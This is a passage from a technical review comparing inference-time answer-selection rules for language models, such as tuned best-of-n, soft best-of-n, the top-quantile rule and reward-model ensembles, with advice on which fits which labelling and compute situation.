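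Calculating the weights directly from the models' correlations, without optimization, was unreliable. For Gemma's answers it gave 43.4%, no better than a single answer. The main experiments used only small models and covered only mathematics and multiple-choice questions with pictures, so they show little about selection for helpfulness or safety. The method also needs labels to fit its weights, whereas Weaver, which combines weak verifiers, infers most of what it needs from agreement between verifiers.

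### Labels and the comparison with tuned best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, best-of-Poisson, the chi-squared rule and the top-quantile rule require an operator to choose λ, μ, β or M instead of n. To choose well, the operator needs true labels for high-scoring answers, and could use the same labels to find the best n for plain best-of-n. Comparing a tuned new rule with plain best-of-n at an untuned n therefore mostly measures the value of the labels. The worst-member ensemble is the only method without such a parameter, but finding errors that all its members share still requires labels.

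The HedgeTune paper suggests tuning on a stand-in for the true reward, such as a stronger reward model or a language-model judge, which is cheaper than collecting human labels. But if the stand-in and the reward model used for selection overrate the same answers, the tuned parameter will be too large.

Unlike a tuned n, the new rules let the operator control compute and selection strength separately. In plain best-of-n, n sets both. With soft best-of-n or the top-quantile rule, the operator can fix the selection strength and vary the number of samples with the available compute. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever this separation is not needed.

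### Which method fits which situation

If the operator has labels for typical prompts and a fixed budget, plain best-of-n with a tuned n is the best starting point. Among rules that always draw a fixed number of samples, it needs the fewest to reach a given proxy win rate. No published comparison here shows a clear loss from using it.

The top-quantile rule is the better choice if the number of samples changes from prompt to prompt, or if rare answers could do serious harm. The operator can set M from the highest acceptable rate of harm. This requires an estimate of the rate of harm under the reference policy, but no labels for top-scoring answers. If M is small, the rule gives up some quality on prompts where the reward model is reliable.

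Soft best-of-n suits rewards whose numerical size has a real meaning, such as the measured speed of a program. It can then favour a rare, very valuable answer without diverging much from the base model just to rank ordinary ones. For ordinary reward model scores, using ranks is safer. Best-of-Poisson is useful mainly when even best-of-2 selects too strongly. The chi-squared rule has the strongest theoretical support when expected reward matters and the reward model's mean squared error is known to be small, but it is worth adopting only if it beats best-of-n with a tuned n on labelled data.

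An ensemble is worth the extra compute when training labels are noisy or when members with different pretraining are available. It works well with any of these selection rules because it changes only the scores. A weighted pool makes sense if the operator already runs several different models and has a few hundred labelled examples.

None of the new selection rules helps when the verifier outputs only 1 or 0, because plain best-of-n already picks at random among the accepted answers. Soft selection would sometimes return a rejected answer, which lowers accuracy whenever the verifier is better than chance.
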